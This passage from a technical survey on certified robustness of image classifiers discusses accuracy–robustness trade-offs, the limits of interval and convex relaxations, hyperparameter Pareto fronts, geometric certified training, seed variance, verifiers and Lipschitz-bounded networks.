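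An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.1 can move each weak feature by that amount against the label. As a group, the weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, and accuracy falls from 99.7% to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 90% with or without the attack, so robustness here lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points.

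In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and co-workers proved that no classifier avoids this conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability *p* and clean accuracy is 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With *p* = 0.9, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% accuracy under attack. An attacked example whose strong feature is right looks just like a clean example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with high clean accuracy has to favour the other class on such inputs, so it gets most of these attacked examples wrong, and they are nine times as common as the clean examples they resemble.

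The proof uses no verifier or relaxation, so better bounds can't recover this part of the lost accuracy. But it applies to an invented distribution and doesn't estimate the loss for photographs. Kaulen and colleagues note that the trade-off is well known in adversarial training but mostly unexplored for deterministic certified training.

This conflict should be weaker for semantic families with one or two parameters, because a rotation or a brightness shift can't push thousands of weak features in separately chosen directions. The conflict returns if the parameter range is wide enough to change the label, as when rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

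### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Slack in the bounds adds to the training loss, so a tighter relaxation should give a better network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy that any weights can reach is at least as high with the tighter one. This is because, with the looser relaxation's best weights, the tighter one certifies every image that the looser one does.

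Their experiments gave the opposite result. They measured each relaxation's tightness on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε. Then they trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss changes continuously with the weights | Low sensitivity to the weights | MNIST, ε = 0.3: certified (%) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: certified (%) |
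|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, without blending in IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

DeepZ is a zonotope method. hBox uses intervals only for ReLUs whose input may be positive or negative, and tracks everything else exactly. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so the theorem applies to these two methods, yet training with hBox produced worse networks than training with IBP on both datasets. The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser, which gradient descent is not.

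A network with a single weight *w* shows how a loss can jump. Let *x* lie in [−1, 1] and let the output be ReLU(*x* + *w*) + 1. For any *w* between −1 and 1, the smallest output is exactly 1, and IBP finds it. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by either zero or the ReLU's own input, depending on which end of the input interval is farther from zero. As *w* rises past 0, CROWN switches from zero to the ReLU's input and its bound on the output drops from 1 to almost 0, a jump that the gradient on either side does not reflect.

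Sensitivity describes how complicated the bounds are as functions of the weights. IBP's bounds are piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. CROWN and DeepZ divide by the width of each uncertain interval, and these fractions compound from layer to layer. With four linear layers of 100 neurons each, the bounds can in the worst case be ratios of polynomials of degree 18 million. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

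Jovanović and colleagues also varied these properties on purpose. When they widened the IBP intervals before every ReLU by a fixed 1, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from about 86% to 80.0%. Widening them by smaller amounts that changed in steps made the intervals strictly tighter but introduced a few jumps, and accuracy reached 81.8%. With a thousand times as many jumps, accuracy averaged only 57.0% and varied widely between runs. So tightness helps when little else changes, but frequent jumps can lower accuracy by far more than tightness raises it.

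Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations by removing their jumps usually made the bounds looser or more sensitive, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP. Training schemes that mix relaxations can do better, as the blended form of CROWN-IBP often does.

### What networks with tight bounds can express

The loss of clean accuracy may remain even with a perfect optimiser, because there may be no network that has tight bounds and computes the right function. Interval bounds lose information when two paths from the same input meet again. For example, |*x*| equals ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). For *x* in [−1, 1], each ReLU lies in [0, 1], so IBP gives [0, 2] for the sum, although the true range is [0, 1].

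*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves an impossibility theorem about this weakness. In the theorem, three points at −2, 0 and 2 on a line have alternating labels, and the network must be robust all the way to the midpoints between them. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this, but interval bounds cannot prove it for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

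The result for networks with a single hidden layer also covers regions that don't touch. If each point needs a robust radius of α, where α = 1 would reach the midpoint between neighboring points, such a network can't provably classify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more alternating points. At α = 0.5, this means it can't provably classify nine or more.

Deeper networks can avoid that limit. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds correct to within that tolerance on every box. The two results are compatible because the impossible task allows no tolerance where the regions meet. Interval bounds therefore don't rule out accurate certified classifiers in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a seven-layer network is big enough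 or that training will find the right weights.

Baader and colleagues asked which functions a network can compute with exactly correct bounds. For functions of one variable, the answer improves with the relaxation:

- IBP can handle functions that only rise or only fall, but not every convex function.
- CROWN can also handle convex functions.
- Relaxations that treat several neurons of a layer together can handle every continuous function made of straight pieces.

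With two or more variables, no relaxation that treats neurons one at a time can exactly bound even the maximum of two numbers. For inputs *x* and *y* in [0, 1], max(*x*, *y*) can be written as *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). Since *x* − *y* lies in [−1, 1], the tightest linear upper bound on the ReLU is (*x* − *y* + 1)/2. Adding *y* gives an upper bound of (*x* + *y* + 1)/2 on the output, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. By the theorem, no other way of building the function removes the error.

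Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that treating whole layers together isn't enough to guarantee exact bounds either. In their example, the possible outputs of two neurons form a triangle near the origin with two spikes along the axes, which end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). Any convex shape that contains both tips also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which the neurons can't output. The next layers compute a function that is 0 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at every possible output, so the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0. In other networks the error can be arbitrarily large.

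Adding suitable neurons to the network or cutting the input set into convex pieces makes exact bounds possible again. Parameter splitting does the latter. For a family with one parameter that acts linearly, such as blur strength, the margin on a given image is piecewise linear in that parameter. Cutting wherever a neuron switches on or off makes the margin linear on each piece, so CROWN is exact there. A pixel box would need cuts in thousands of dimensions. Semantic families with few parameters therefore have a theoretical advantage in this respect, although one set of weights still has to work for every image.

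### Pareto fronts for pixel training

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, so a single pair of scores is little basis for judging the method. Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts instead. A setting is on the front if no other setting improves one score without lowering the other.

Their search works as follows:

1. Train a network with some choice of learning rate, schedule, attack strength, loss weights and the other settings.
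2. Estimate its certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers, which give a lower bound.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts both scores, with its uncertainty, for settings not yet tried.
4. Choose the next setting where the expected growth of the area under the front is largest, and repeat for 100 training runs.
5. Do this from three random starting points, merge the fronts, and run the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on representative settings with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

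The search excluded extreme trade-offs, such as networks with less than 40% certified accuracy at 2/255. For each method, the table compares CTBench's scores with those of the listed setting from the new fronts that has the higher clean accuracy. Entries are clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: CTBench | 2026 search | CIFAR-10, 8/255: CTBench | 2026 search | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255: CTBench | 2026 search |
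|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 |

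Much of the apparent progress since 2018 came from tuning the older methods poorly. At 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP in best certified accuracy was 7.3 points in CTBench but only 3.6 points after the search. The newer methods still led plain IBP at 2/255 after the search. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and plain IBP is among the best choices at the end with high clean accuracy.

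At small radii, SABR tends to give higher clean accuracy and MTL-IBP higher certified accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, SABR's setting in the table has 2.3 points more clean accuracy than MTL-IBP's and three points less certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR also leads on clean accuracy, but MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy, 64.54%, is 0.1 points above SABR's best, which is well within the variation between training runs.

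On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the final verification took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for SABR. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these times to 208 and 227 hours, respectively, and left the fronts unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues therefore call for future work to develop networks that take less compute to verify.

### The same trade-off in geometric training

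Certified Geometric Training (CGT) has its own parameter, ν, which sets how wide a slice of the variation family each training step bounds. Yang and colleagues trained networks using five slice widths and certified them all using slices of one fixed width. The widths in the table are multiples of the width used for certification.

| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2%: training width | 1× | 1.5× | 2× | 2.5× | 3× |
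|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (%) | 73.5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 66.6 |
| Certified (%) | 45.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 50.8 |

| Tiny-ImageNet, scaling ±2%: training width | 1× | 3× | 5× | 7× | 9× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (%) | 28.3 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Certified (%) | 8.4 | 13.7 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

Slice width has much the same effect as ε in pixel training. Wider slices lower clean accuracy but raise the share of correct answers that can be certified, from 62% to 76% on CIFAR-10 and from 30% to 64% on Tiny-ImageNet. Training on slices wider than the test pieces helps, just as pixel training often benefits from a larger ε than the one used in testing. Beyond a certain width, the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain, as it does at 3× on CIFAR-10.

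The CGT sweep varied one setting on two benchmarks, whereas the pixel fronts come from 300 runs that varied all settings together. Kaulen and colleagues found better trade-offs with the full search than by varying only MTL-IBP's loss weight at 2/255, so a full search would probably also find better trade-offs for CGT than these tables show. The sweep also doesn't show whether SABR and MTL-IBP keep their advantage over plain IBP for semantic variations, because CGT uses plain IBP throughout.

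### Network size, resolution and memory

The largest settings in Yang and colleagues' CGT experiments are small by the standards of current vision models. All the runs in the table used one graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory.

| Task | Image size | Layers | Most parameters combined | Seconds per pass through the data | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
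| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 5 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56 × 56, cropped from 64 × 64 | 7 | 1 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Steering angle | 66 × 200 | 9 | 1 | 12 | 3.4 |

A CIFAR-10 network trains in about 12 minutes and a Tiny-ImageNet network in about an hour and a half, so training time isn't the obstacle at this scale. Bounding the images roughly doubles or triples memory use compared with training on randomly transformed images, but most of the GPU's memory is still free.

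Higher resolution would change this, because CGT's interpolation grid starts with an entry for every pair of an old and a new pixel. A 56-by-56 image has 9.8 million such pairs. A standard 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 2.5 billion, and storing an interval for each takes 20 gigabytes at four bytes per endpoint. A program could build the grid in strips to save memory, but deeper networks would still have looser bounds, and each added parameter would still require extra pieces.

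Training with tighter relaxations runs out of memory sooner. Jovanović and colleagues couldn't train even a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with full CROWN. Sun and colleagues attribute the wide use of randomised smoothing to the poor scaling of deterministic methods.

### Variation between random seeds

Networks that differ only in their random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images, can have very different certified accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and tried to certify each on the same 100 images. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points, while certified accuracy at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a dataset of images of frost on Mars, the standard deviation of certified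 accuracy reached 11.8 points.

These networks were trained in the ordinary way, so nothing in the loss controlled how certifiable they were. The test radius is also in the range where scores vary most. The average falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference in the radius a network withstands greatly changes its score.

Le and Cao point out that the deviation on MNIST exceeds the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reports confidence intervals. The comparison is unfair to papers whose networks are trained for robustness. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their certified networks with three seeds each, the largest standard deviation was 0.5 points. By that measure, most gaps between the newest pixel methods are too small to matter, but the gap between CGT and training on random rotations is large enough. Yang and colleagues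 do not report how much CGT's results vary between seeds, so the changes over the last step or two of their sweep over ν could be noise.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 verification competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, included networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a vision transformer, and VGG16, a 16-layer network for full-size ImageNet images. Complete verifiers therefore now accept far larger networks than certified training usually produces, although they may not be able to prove much about them. Each benchmark had a total time limit of six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes per query for 100 queries.

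Semantic certificates multiply the verification time. CGT's certificate for a 10-degree rotation requires 100,000 checks per image, which would take a complete verifier 250 days at 3.6 minutes per check. A complete verifier is practical here only if tighter bounds reduce the number of checks to a few dozen.

VNN-LIB 2.0, a file format introduced in 2026 for stating what to prove, may help. The previous version couldn't express linear relations between inputs, so a benchmark for semantic variations had to encode the variation in extra network layers. The new version has a formal grammar and allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one query. In principle, a developer could use it to state directly that each pixel lies between two linear functions of an angle.

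### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

Instead of training a network until a verifier can bound it, a developer can build one whose bound is known from the start. If no change to the input can change the scores by more than *L* times its own length, the network has the Lipschitz constant *L*. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate. For an image whose smallest margin is *m*, no change shorter than

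$$\frac{m}{L\,2^{1/q}}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1,$$

can alter the prediction, where *p* names the way of measuring length. For ordinary Euclidean length, *p* and *q* are both 2 and the factor is √2. A margin of 0.5 with *L* = 1 certifies every change shorter than 0.35.

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The layers' constants multiply, as in LipsLev, the text method, so the usual design keeps each one at 1. This avoids intervals, relaxations and branch and bound, but the certified radius can still be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest misclassified input. The constraint also limits what the network can compute, so clean accuracy again falls, as it does for SortNet on Tiny-ImageNet.

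On its own, such a certificate covers few semantic variations. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 is a change of length 5.5, about 16 times the radius in the example. Parameter splitting extends the coverage by shifting the image to evenly spaced brightness levels, running the network once at each, and checking that the certified distances overlap. With a radius of 0.35 at every level, 16 runs cover all shifts between −0.1 and 0.1.

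Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) covers rotations in this way, but it needs thousands of noisy copies of the image at each angle, and its certificate is probabilistic. A Lipschitz-bounded network would need only one forward pass per angle and would give a deterministic certificate. However, it would have to keep a large margin at every angle, so it would probably also need training on rotated images.
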